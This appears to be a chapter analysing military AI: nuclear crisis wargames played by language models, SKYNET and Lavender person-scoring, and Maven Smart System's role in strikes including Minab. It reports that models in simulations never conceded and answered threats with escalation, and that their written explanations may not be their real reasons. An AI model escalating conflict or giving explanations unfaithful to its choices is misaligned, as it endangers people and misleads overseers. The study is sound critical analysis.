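In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) set newer models against each other as leaders of two nuclear-armed powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 available actions were described in words and ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time.

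No model ever made a concession or withdrew, even when it was losing badly. At most, the models reduced the level of violence. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. The models rarely launched all-out nuclear attacks, but Payne found no sign that the taboo on using nuclear weapons restrained them.

A deadline changed the results considerably. Against the other two models, GPT-5.2 won none of its games without a time limit and 75% of those with one, while Claude Sonnet 4's win rate fell from 100% to 33%. A test without a deadline would therefore have been misleading about how GPT-5.2 behaved under pressure. But the samples are small, since GPT-5.2 won six games and lost six overall and so must have played four without a deadline and eight with one. If the deadline made no difference, all six wins would fall in the deadline games by chance about 3% of the time.

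Jensen and colleagues, from the think tank CSIS and Scale AI, asked far more questions but did not let the crises develop. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about the spread and control of nuclear weapons. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences to some versions. They gave each prompt to each of eight models five times and got about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force.

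ERNIE, from China's Baidu, chose one of the two nuclear options least often, in 8% of answers, and GLM, from another Chinese developer, chose one most often, in 23%. Almost all of GLM's nuclear answers were threats. Google's Gemini recommended actual nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of answers, but it also recommended no escalation most often, in 58%. A single ranking of the models from peaceful to aggressive would therefore misrepresent Gemini.

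The models' answers also changed with details of the question. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Three models chose them more often after the researchers added sentences saying the state's survival was at risk and mentioning a nuclear strike as a possible response. Some of this variation could be reasonable, since a weaker state may depend more on nuclear threats, but Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their design whether it was.

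Repeating a prompt could also change the answer. All five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. For comparison, a model that gave its most common answer to a prompt 84% of the time would give five identical answers about 42% of the time. An adviser who asked such a model once would get an answer other than its most common one about one time in six, and would have no sign that it was unusual.

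Researchers disagree about what these exercises reveal. Payne considers them a powerful tool for strategic analysis, provided that researchers check them against known patterns of human reasoning. He treats the models' written explanations as direct evidence of how they reason about an opponent. The explanations are relevant, but a model can write a convincing explanation that isn't the actual reason for its choice. Models have also learned from a lot of scholarship and fiction about nuclear crises, and may be continuing a familiar kind of story.

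Payne's rules may also have encouraged escalation. Every game had a winner, so a model that backed down could expect to lose. Random accidents always replaced a chosen action with a more escalatory one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was one. Only models played, so the tournament cannot show that people would have been more restrained under the same rules. The experiment by Lamparth and co-authors included people, so it is better evidence on that point, although its models are older.

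Jensen and colleagues are more cautious about what they have measured. They attribute a tendency to a model only if it persists when they repeat the question or reorder the answers. They chose multiple-choice questions to make answers easy to compare, not to imitate how a government would use a model. A fixed list can leave out options a real adviser might suggest, such as a private message to the opponent, a delay or a request for more intelligence.

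The rates of nuclear use in such games are therefore poor predictions of what would happen in a real crisis. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have also said in some form that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But unstable recommendations are a problem at any level of force, and they are easy to test for. A headquarters could run the same question through its planning software five times, with the options in a different order each time, and show the commander how often the software ranked each option first.

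## SKYNET and Lavender: scoring people as suspected militants

DASH and COA-GPT planned against enemy units that someone had already identified. Two other programs reportedly predicted which people in a civilian population belonged to an armed group. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used SKYNET to look for al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan, and Israeli intelligence officers have described using Lavender to mark suspected militants in Gaza. The Israeli military disputes their account.

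### How a model scores strangers

Developers start with people whom an agency already believes to be members of a militant group. They collect measurements of each person, called features, such as how often the person's phone moves or which numbers it calls. A model learns which combinations of features set these people apart, then scores everyone else by how closely their features match. Staff choose a threshold, and the software marks everyone who scores above it.

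Membership in an armed group can't be seen on camera, so a man's score is a prediction of what a thorough investigation would find. This prediction is harder to check than a ViEWS forecast, which can be compared with events once the forecast month has passed. An agency may learn whether the prediction was right by arresting the suspect, but it may never find out if it kills him.

Sometimes there is no clear answer to whether someone is a militant. One analyst may include a man who left the group years ago, or who helps it without pay, and another may not. Using a model cannot resolve this disagreement, because the model learns the definition used by the people who chose its training examples.

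### Seven couriers and 55 million phones

Most of what the public knows about SKYNET comes from the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a leaked set of top-secret slides dated June 2012. The NSA knew the phones of a handful of couriers and wanted to find other phones that "behave similarly". It used metadata, the records of a phone's calls and locations, to calculate 80 features for each phone. For example, the couriers' phones connected to more cell towers than typical Pakistani phones because their owners travelled more. The NSA then scored about 55 million phones that had been in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The number of people scored may differ, since one person may own several phones and a family may share one.

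The NSA had only seven known couriers to learn from. For each one, it trained the model on the other six, then compared that courier's score with those of 100,000 random phones, which it assumed did not belong to couriers.

The first model averaged the known couriers into one typical profile and scored every phone by its distance from that profile. A later model, a random forest, combined the votes of many decision trees. The NSA then added training examples for the random forest, using phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier".

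| Method | Other phones flagged when the model catches half the couriers | Phones already under NSA surveillance in the top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 0.13 |
| Average profile | 20% | not given |
| Random forest, seven couriers | 0.18% | 1 |
| Random forest, extra examples | 0.008% | 6 |

With a false-alarm rate of 0.008%, the better model would have wrongly flagged 4,400 of 55 million phones. At the earlier rate of 0.18%, there would have been 99,000 false alarms. Nobody knows how many couriers there were. If there were 100, the better model would have caught 50 of them, and only 1.1% of the phones it flagged would have belonged to couriers. Even with 1,000 couriers, the figure would be about 10%.

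Such a list could still be useful for surveillance, since analysts could investigate the flagged phones further. In the example with 100 couriers, a flagged phone is over 6,000 times as likely to belong to a courier as a randomly chosen phone. But if a military attacked the people on the list, about 99% of its targets would not be couriers.

The 0.008% false-alarm rate is also uncertain. It amounts to about eight false alarms among the 100,000 test phones, so the true rate could plausibly produce anywhere from roughly 1,900 to 8,700 false alarms in the full population. The catch rate is even less certain. A model that finds four of seven couriers could plausibly have a true catch rate anywhere from 18% to 90%.

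With so few examples, a model can easily fit coincidental patterns. A feature unrelated to being a courier has about a 1 in 32 chance of putting all six training couriers on the same side of the population's median. Among 80 such features, two or three would do so by chance. The seven couriers may also have resembled each other because they belonged to the same network. If so, the test would exaggerate how well the model could find couriers in other networks.

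Patrick Ball, a data scientist at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, found a further problem in how the NSA tested the model. Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* describes a test in which the NSA showed the model six couriers and all the ordinary phones before testing whether it could find the seventh courier. If the NSA did this, the model had already learned that those phones were harmless, and it would raise more false alarms on phones it had never seen. According to Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people*, Ball called the methods "ridiculously optimistic".

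The extra examples had drawbacks as well as benefits. A report containing the word "courier" may also mention people who are not couriers. The NSA kept only phones with what it called "interesting" travel patterns, so the model was partly learning the analysts' own idea of how couriers travel. One measure of how highly the model ranked the hidden courier also worsened, from about 1/10 to 1/14. The closing slide combines the older model's ranking score with the newer one's false-alarm rate.

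### The journalist at the top of the list

Among phones that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore, the one with the highest score probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist. An NSA slide identified him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood who worked for Al Jazeera. Zaidan, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden before the September 2001 attacks, denies any association with al-Qaeda. His work required him to talk to people connected to terrorists and to travel where terrorists operated. His phone activity may have resembled a courier's, as the model's score indicated, but that would show that such a resemblance is weak evidence that someone is a courier.

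No public evidence shows that SKYNET's scores led directly to strikes. Zaidan sued the US government, believing that his score had put him on a list of people it might kill. The US District Court for the District of Columbia dismissed his claim in 2018 (*Zaidan v. Trump*). The judge saw "no evidence of fact or logic" that everyone on the SKYNET list was also on a kill list, and noted that Zaidan had not alleged a strike on anyone listed. But she was ruling on whether his allegations were sufficient, before the government had to produce any records, so her decision doesn't prove that the scores played no part in a strike. Privacy International's headline about thousands of deaths still goes well beyond the evidence.

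The case also shows how hard it is to challenge such a score. Zaidan learned of his score only through a leak, and he could not sue the government over the consequences without evidence that it kept secret.

### Lavender's score

The Lavender case concerns actual strikes. *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the news site +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call, draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war after Hamas's attack of 7 October 2023. All six said they had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets. They spoke anonymously, so most readers cannot check their accounts.

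According to the officers, the army needed Lavender because its targeting policy changed. In earlier wars it bombed only senior militants in their homes. There were a few dozen such targets, and an officer cross-checked the evidence on each one, found his address and confirmed when he was there. After 7 October the army made every member of Hamas's military wing a target for bombing at home, whatever his rank. That meant tens of thousands of people, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones.

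The officers said Lavender used surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents and gave almost all of them a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. At its peak it marked 37,000 people, or 1.6% of the population and a much larger share of adult men. Abraham does not list Lavender's features. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, describes a similar machine and suggests features such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months, though many civilians also change phones in wartime.

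Unlike SKYNET, Lavender had plenty of known members to learn from, but its developers reportedly defined membership loosely. A source who worked with the team that trained it said the training examples included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, some of them civil defence workers. A model that learns to treat a few rescue workers' calls as typical of militants will give other rescue workers high scores. The officers said that Lavender wrongly flagged police and civil defence workers, as well as militants' relatives, people who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once belonged to a militant.

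### What "10% error" means

About two weeks into the war, according to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had marked. The staff judged 90% of the results correct, and the army then authorised officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying intelligence.

Lavender's 10% error rate is the share of flagged people who did not belong on the list, whereas SKYNET's 0.008% is the share of ordinary phones that the model flagged. If Lavender wrongly marked 10% of 37,000 people, it marked 3,700 people in error, or about 0.16% of the residents who were not militants. That rate is about 20 times SKYNET's, but Lavender's list would still have been far more accurate, because members of Hamas's military wing were much more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda couriers were in Pakistan.

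The figure of 3,700 is only a rough estimate. A sample of 300 with 10% errors is compatible with a true error rate of about 7 to 14%, and the threshold and the number of people marked changed after the check. A bigger problem is that the definition of an error is unclear. Abraham describes the 90% in one passage as accuracy in identifying affiliation with Hamas, and in another as the share who belonged to its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza, so a police officer might be affiliated with it without belonging to its military wing. If the staff who checked the sample counted any affiliation with Hamas as correct, more than 10% of those marked could have been outside the military wing.

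One officer, B., said he trusted the statistical approach more than "a soldier who lost a friend two days ago", and that everyone there had lost people on 7 October. Grieving analysts under pressure might have made more mistakes per target, but they could not have investigated 37,000 people in the time available. If they had reviewed 50 targets and got 20% wrong, they would have made ten mistakes. The number of errors depends on how many targets a system produces as well as on its accuracy.

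### Why a threshold is a policy decision

B. said that on days with too few targets above the threshold, "we attacked at a lower threshold", because superiors kept demanding more. He said that when the definition of a Hamas operative was broader, the machine started flagging civil defence workers and police officers. An invented set of scores shows the effect of lowering the threshold.

| Score | People | Real members | Wrongly marked |
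|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 10,000 | 9,500 | 500 |
| 80–89 | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| 70–79 | 10,000 | 6,000 | 4,000 |

With a threshold of 90, 5% of the people marked are not members. With a threshold of 70, the overall error rate is about 22%, but 40% of the people added by lowering the threshold from 80 to 70 are not members. The average error rate therefore understates the risk of error for the people a lower threshold adds. However, the threshold of 90 leaves 14,000 real members unmarked.

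The software cannot work out which threshold is right, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Suppose an army considers killing a non-member by mistake *k* times as bad as leaving a real member alive. If *p* is the chance that a person is a member, and nobody else is at risk, an attack is worthwhile on those terms only when

*p* > *k* / (*k* + 1)

For *k* = 9 the chance has to be above 90%. Attacking people in the 70–79 band, where the chance is 60%, makes sense only if *k* is below 1.5. A data scientist can estimate *p*, but somebody with authority over the use of force has to choose *k*. An officer who lowers the threshold to fill a quota is choosing a lower *k*, perhaps without realising it.

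The formula also leaves out bystanders, who may die whether or not the score is right. If the expected harm to them outweighs the benefit of killing a real member, no score is high enough. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army allowed the killing of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant whom Lavender had marked. (International law has its own rules on proportionality and on precautions before an attack.)

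In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, Colonel Yoav, who headed the data science and AI centre of Unit 8200, described how his unit would rank people by their similarity to known militants and then "determine the threshold". He added that humans made the final decisions. Abraham treats the system in the lecture as similar to Lavender, but the colonel was describing its use in 2021, and Abraham does not quote him naming it.

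### Twenty seconds and a home address

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, checking only that the person was a man. At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 targets in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour shifts. An officer could quickly tell a person's sex from their voice, and the army assumed that any woman marked as a target was a mistake because the military wings had no women.

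This check would catch the error if a militant's wife had his phone, but not if his son or brother had it. B. said that phones passed to another man caused most of Lavender's mistakes. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". By his account, he was in a similar position to the duty officer in the invented river example, except that he was following the procedure. Even a reviewer free of automation bias would miss these errors if the procedure only required checking the target's sex.

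Other software then linked the marked men to their family homes. One program, Where's Daddy?, tracked thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. Officers said the army attacked junior militants at home, usually at night, because they were easier to find there, and mostly used unguided bombs to save expensive ones. One officer said that when the number of attacks fell, he added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative. He later thought this was a serious decision for someone at his level to make.

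Each step brought its own errors. Abraham's article, reprinted in Transcend Media Service's *'Lavender'* (2024), describes a 3 a.m. strike aimed at a man who had come home by 8 p.m. but had then moved to another house. Two other families with children were in the building. If 90% of the marked people were militants, 80% were still at home when the bomb fell, and the two were unrelated, only 72% of strikes would hit a house with a militant in it.

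According to the officers, software also estimated how many civilians were in each house. It took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the estimated share of the neighbourhood's people who had left. If half had left, a house with ten residents counted as five people. Families tend to leave together, so some houses would be full and others empty, even though the estimate might be right on average. An alert that the target was home suggested that his house was one of the full ones, so the estimate was probably too low for the houses the army was about to bomb. B. said the limit fell at one point to five civilians per junior target, so a house with ten people inside could have fallen within the limit because the software counted only five.

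In earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after such a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. The officers said the army dropped this check for junior suspects to save time. Without the check, nobody could learn whether the error rate was still 10% after the threshold moved. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI, found no indication of any process for correcting the model while it was in use.

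### The Gospel and buildings

News reports often discuss Lavender together with the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), but the Gospel proposes buildings from which militants supposedly operate. Sylvia (2025) also describes Fire Factory, a system for planning air strikes quickly that the Israeli military first used in combat in 2021.

| System | Reported output | What a reviewer would have to establish |
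|---|---|---|
| Lavender | A person with a score | Whether the person belongs to an armed group's military wing |
| Where's Daddy? | An alert that a marked person is home | Whether it is the right person, and whether he is still there |
| The Gospel | A building | Whether militants use it, and who else is inside |
| Fire Factory | Analysis for planning air strikes | Whether the proposed attack suits the target |

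A building's military use is somewhat easier to check than a person's membership in a militant group, because a drone may see fighters or weapons going in. But the Gospel can also produce targets very quickly. The Conversation cites an earlier +972 report in which a former intelligence officer called the Gospel "a mass assassination factory".

### The Israeli military's reply

The Israeli military rejects the officers' description of Lavender. A spokesman, Nadav Shoshani, called it "a mere database that cross-checks existing information on operatives in terrorist organizations", according to Space War. He said that other militaries had similar databases, that Lavender was not a list of people eligible for attack, and that it supported human analysis without replacing it. He also said the military's directives require every analyst to make an independent analysis before designating a target.

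In its reply to Abraham, the military denied using AI to incriminate people or having a kill list. It called its systems "auxiliary tools" and said an analyst had to verify that each target was legitimate under its directives and international law. It said it assessed the military advantage and expected civilian harm for each target individually, and did not attack when the harm would be excessive. It blamed Hamas for placing fighters and weapons among civilians. Abraham's sources partly agreed, but said the army routinely chose to bomb suspects in homes where no military activity was taking place.

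IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets* quotes a broader denial that the Israeli military has any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. In a June 2024 statement, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) described its tools as big data processing of a kind that organisations use worldwide, and said its aim was to make military activity more precise.

Some of this is compatible with the officers' account, since the directives may have required an independent analysis that officers under pressure did not carry out. Space War points out that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas target, so a database of purported members is in effect a list of potential targets. But the two sides contradict each other on whether the software rates most of Gaza's population or only organises information about people analysts have already identified.

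Later reporting supports parts of both accounts. In a Washington Post investigation of the Gospel and other tools, republished by the NZ Herald, an intelligence official said that an officer had to sign off on any recommendation. The military told the Post that the tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm. According to a December 2024 summary in The Jerusalem Post, the investigation also found that senior officers had argued over whether the tools' recommendations received enough scrutiny and whether the focus on AI had weakened Israeli intelligence. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools the military was using in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

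Officers could give the required signature after a 20-second check, so the official's statement does not settle how carefully they reviewed targets. The 20-second and 37,000 figures come from Abraham's sources, and RUSI also relies on his report for the 10% error rate. These figures could be checked against the military's own records if those include the scores, each change of threshold and the time an officer spent on each approval. The share of targets that analysts rejected would be especially informative, because if Lavender was wrong about 10% of the people it marked and analysts examined each case independently, they should have rejected roughly one in ten.

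## Maven Smart System: from image analysis to the 2026 strikes on Iran

The United States has been more open than Israel about its targeting software, which began with drone video. By 2017 American forces were recording more of it than their analysts could watch, so Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, created a task force to have machine-learning software go through it first. The effort became known as Project Maven. In 2026 its descendant, Maven Smart System (MSS), helped staff pick priority targets and weapons for the American air campaign against Iran, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026).

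### From drone video to a targeting platform

Google was an early partner in the project but left in 2018, after some employees objected to working on lethal weapons. Palantir, a data analysis company, replaced it. By 2020 the Air Force wanted to use Maven for more than scanning footage. FedScoop's *Air Force moving Project Maven into Advanced Battle Management System portfolio* describes a plan to make it part of a network linking "every sensor to every shooter". The Air Force's head of acquisition complained that airmen were still watching screens and passing on what they saw by radio.

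In 2022 the Pentagon split parts of the project between two organisations, and two products now carry the name Maven. Breaking Defense's *AI ‘unchained’* (2025) explains the difference. NGA Maven finds objects in pictures and video, and belongs to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite and aerial imagery. MSS, which Palantir builds, is a wider platform that combines satellite intelligence, reports on the readiness of friendly units, social media posts and many other sources in one interface. The CDAO, the Pentagon office that relaunched GIDE, runs MSS.

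Even careful writers confuse MSS with NGA Maven. The New York Times (2026) described MSS as NGA's system, and a think-tank history of MSS includes a figure of 20,000 active users that NGA's director had given for NGA Maven. The two products can also fail in different ways. NGA Maven might misidentify a bus as a missile launcher, while MSS can pass on an old database entry about a building without any software having analyzed an image of it.

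The Army's XVIII Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System (MSS) in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Federal News Network's *Scarlet Dragon exercises, Maven Smart System paving the way for AI adoption* (2024) credits a few officers who understood software, artillery and the Pentagon's contracting rules. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that the corps first tried MSS in August 2020 and that the test did not go especially well. By 2022 MSS was central to the corps' targeting. In May 2024 the Army awarded Palantir a five-year, $480 million contract to extend it to thousands of users at five combatant commands (Defense News, *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*, 2024). All the combatant commands had licences by early 2026.

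### One target from detection to approval

The table follows an imaginary missile launcher through the process. The functions come from Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco's list for systems of this kind, and the human roles come from a Bloomberg investigation, which the Los Angeles Times published as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Some headquarters may arrange the steps differently.

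| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Marks a possible launcher in a satellite image | An analyst may check the image |
| Combine | Puts the launcher on a map with reports and database entries about the site | Choose what to display |
| Nominate | Ranks it among other possible targets | Accept or reject it |
| Match | Suggests weapons and units that could hit it | Choose one |
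| Review | Displays the file | Imagery specialists, targeting staff and lawyers examine it |
| Approve | Nothing | A commander decides |
| Send | Formats and transmits the order | A crew launches the weapon |

The software can handle detection, combination and transmission on its own. In nomination and matching, it proposes options that people can refuse. Approval is the only step without a machine contribution, but software has helped to rank the target and fill the file the commander receives. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes staff planning strikes by clicking, dragging and dropping in a single program, which cuts hours or days of work to minutes.

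A naval base or a headquarters can enter the process at the second step, because it has been in an intelligence database for years and nobody needs to detect it. The software takes in its existing classification along with the other data. If that classification is wrong, good image recognition won't correct it unless someone arranges for the software to analyze images of the site again.

Language models have a part in this too, though accounts of it differ. The New York Times reported that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, helps identify points of interest but "does not directly create targets". The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reported that Claude, inside MSS, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. Both could be right if a suggestion was only a place for staff to consider. Neither account settles how many of those places the staff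 already had on a list. (Anthropic was meanwhile in a dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military use of its models.)

### What the figures on scale measure

The most repeated claim about Maven is that 20 people can now do targeting work that took 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, NGA's director, said in May 2025 that a 20-person team at the XVIII Airborne Corps had matched or exceeded the 2003 cell's performance using both NGA Maven and MSS. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco date the achievement to 2022 and trace the figure to an earlier study by CSET and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory.

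This figure measures only the labour of the people in the cell. It excludes the analysts who maintain the databases and the engineers who keep the software running, and it does not measure how many targets each team got right. Sensors, networks, weapons and much else also changed in those 19 years, so the software cannot account for all of the hundredfold reduction.

Whitworth also said that Army leaders wanted units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour about which targets to choose or dismiss. In a 20-person cell with one person reviewing each target, each decision would get 72 seconds. That is more than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer described, but adding a second reviewer for each target would leave each reviewer only 36 seconds.

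In the war on Iran, which the Pentagon called Operation Epic Fury, American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to the Los Angeles Times. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that Defense Department officials credited Maven with helping them identify and bomb more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours. So the pace fell from about 42 targets an hour on the first day to about 14 an hour over the next three, which fits a campaign that opened with a prepared list. Berliner Zeitung's *Palantir-KI Maven* describes staff re-examining and clearing more than 1,000 possible targets in a few days, when similar work had previously taken weeks or months.

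The first-day total therefore reflects preparation and the number of available missiles and aircraft more than how quickly MSS could find new targets. It does not separate targets that software proposed from those already in a database, or measure whether the strikes achieved anything or how many hit the wrong place. Brian Hudson writes in the opinion essay *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, but "supported" could mean anything from proposing the target to showing it on a map. An error rate of 1% across 13,500 strikes would mean 135 mistaken strikes.

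The officials also said that the system processes about 6 million pages of text a day. Reading that much would take 25,000 people, each reading a page every two minutes for eight hours. People can check only a tiny sample of what the software extracts from those pages, and the page count doesn't show how many were relevant or out of date.

In March 2026 the Pentagon made MSS a "program of record", which gives it long-term status and is meant to secure its funding. The decision suggests that senior officials want to keep the system, but it doesn't show how well the system performs. By September the CDAO's head, Cameron Stanley, was describing uses in logistics, force readiness, budgeting and simulation. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes him as saying that MSS had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, which appears to be a rough estimate. ExecutiveGov's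 *Cameron Stanley* (2026) adds that the war had shown that the Pentagon needed a clearer view of how many munitions it had left. On 1 October a new licence opened MSS to the whole Marine Corps, including reserves. About 5,500 Marines had used it in one month that summer, and the Corps had replaced its manual situation reports with a Maven application.

When several jobs depend on one platform, an error in a shared record can affect all of them. The older systems may have been slow and awkward, but separate databases could hold conflicting records of what a building was, and the conflict might have prompted someone to check.

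### Intelligence that no analyst has touched

In June 2025 Whitworth disclosed that NGA was circulating intelligence products made without human involvement, under the standard label "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). According to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*, he said that combatant commanders, the Secretary of Defense and the president needed to know what they were looking at so that they could ask further questions. He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 American intelligence organisations to use such a label routinely.

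The label includes a matrix that separates exploitation (interpreting the image) from dissemination (sending the result to readers). Software fills in the matrix from information about each product. A product that software only distributed still contains an analyst's judgement, but if software also interpreted the image, the reader may be the first human to consider whether the interpretation is right. NGA would not release the template or its full wording, so outsiders cannot tell whether the label also gives the model's error rate or the age of the image, which would help a commander more than knowing that a machine was involved.

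An analyst interpreting a picture can provide context and answers that an automated product may not. The analyst can notice that a supposed launcher is parked outside a school, even if the task was only to count vehicles. A reader can telephone to ask how sure the analyst is and what else the object could be. An analyst who has watched a place for years may also remember what it used to look like. Whitworth wants such analysts to train the models, and he argued that in targeting, warning and navigation a model may have to be "humble enough" to accept a human check. In practice, somebody has to decide which products get that check, because the software has no doubts that would prompt one.

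The label is most useful to a reader who sees the original product, and less useful once MSS has combined that product with others. If the same detection reaches the commander's staff in two reports, they may count it twice, a mistake that could also have inflated Moscow's estimate from RYAN reports. To prevent double counting, MSS would have to record which image each report came from and show this at the time of the decision.

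### A correct detection at Barisha

One night in October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. About 300 metres away, a man named Barakat was riding home from work at an olive press with two friends. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound, but Maven detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat lost his right arm and both friends died.

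Shabibi (2026) recounts the raid in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, which records civilian harm. Maven's role became public only that year, in the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project. The US military rejected Barakat's claim that he was a civilian casualty and never released the results of a second review.

If Barakat's account is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the mistake was in concluding that the people inside were a threat, which was a prediction about their intentions. A test of image recognition would score the detection as a success. The strike might not have happened if Maven had missed the vehicle, but missing it would have been unsafe, because fighters coming to rescue Baghdadi could have arrived in one just like it. However, a tool that finds more vehicles gives commanders more judgements about intent to make in a short time, and some of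 them will be wrong.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

To look beyond the single case of Barisha, Shabibi turned to Somalia, where American forces began using Maven at Baledogle airbase in December 2017, according to Manson's book. The project's engineers had first trained their models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that month with those in the two years after it. The Intercept jointly published the study in November 2026 as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the main numbers, from which the deaths per strike are calculated.

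| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Deaths more than tripled, but most of the increase came with the greater number of strikes. At the old rate of 0.39 civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. So of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 reflect more strikes and 19 reflect more deaths per strike. Maven could have contributed to the rise in strikes by giving commanders more targets, and to the rise in deaths per strike by giving them worse targets.

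A change in the rules for strikes could also explain both parts. In March 2017 President Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities" (The Intercept, 2020), which lifted an Obama-era rule requiring near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. Looser rules would be expected to produce more strikes and more deaths per strike, with or without AI. The change came nine months before Maven arrived, so part of Shabibi's "before" period already falls under the new rules. Splitting the records into three periods, divided at the rule change and at Maven's arrival, would help to separate the two causes, although the middle period would contain few strikes.

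The numbers are also small. If about 9 of 64 strikes harmed civilians before and about 31 of 153 afterwards, a gap at least this wide would appear by chance about a quarter of the time if the underlying risk had stayed the same. The death figures are minimum counts from alleged strikes. Official figures are no substitute because they differ so much from independent estimates. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, an Arabic report citing the Guardian, contrasts the six civilian deaths that US Africa Command has confirmed in Somalia over the years with Airwars' estimate of up to 170.

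The largest gap in the study is that nobody outside the military knows which strikes used Maven. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed, and that without this information it is "nigh impossible" to establish what AI did. He rightly concludes that the Somali data offer no evidence that Maven reduced harm. The joint study's headline is accurate about the order of events, but a reader could easily take it to mean that AI caused the deaths, which the comparison cannot show. The Pentagon could make a better comparison by marking the strikes in which staff used a Maven detection and comparing them with others in the same months under the same rules.

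### Minab and the record nobody corrected

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults.

Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave Bloomberg the fullest account of what went wrong, speaking anonymously. The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the main American intelligence database still listed it as a facility of the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's most powerful military force. Commercial satellite images show that walls and entrances separating the school from the base were complete by 2017. By 2018 there was a football pitch beside brightly painted walls. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes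 at the site, but in a system that did not connect to the main database. Staff later entered the old classification into MSS along with other potential targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day of strikes.

The main fault was therefore outdated data. There is no public evidence that image-recognition software misidentified the school as a base in a current image. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Semafor's sources also blamed people and outdated information.

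The age of the imagery is unclear. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* cites a New York Times finding that targeting officials used seven-year-old imagery that did not show the school. That would date the imagery to about 2019, two years after the dividing walls went up. Either the imagery was older than that, or it showed the changes and nobody recognised what they meant. In the second case, newer imagery might not have prevented the mistake.

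Stale data does not rule out fault in the software's users or in how they used it. Officials said that some staff at US Central Command, which carried out the strike, had expected MSS to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The investigators could not say why staff expected this. If staff think the software is checking the age of a record, they have less reason to check it themselves and are reassured when they see no warnings, which is a case of automation bias.

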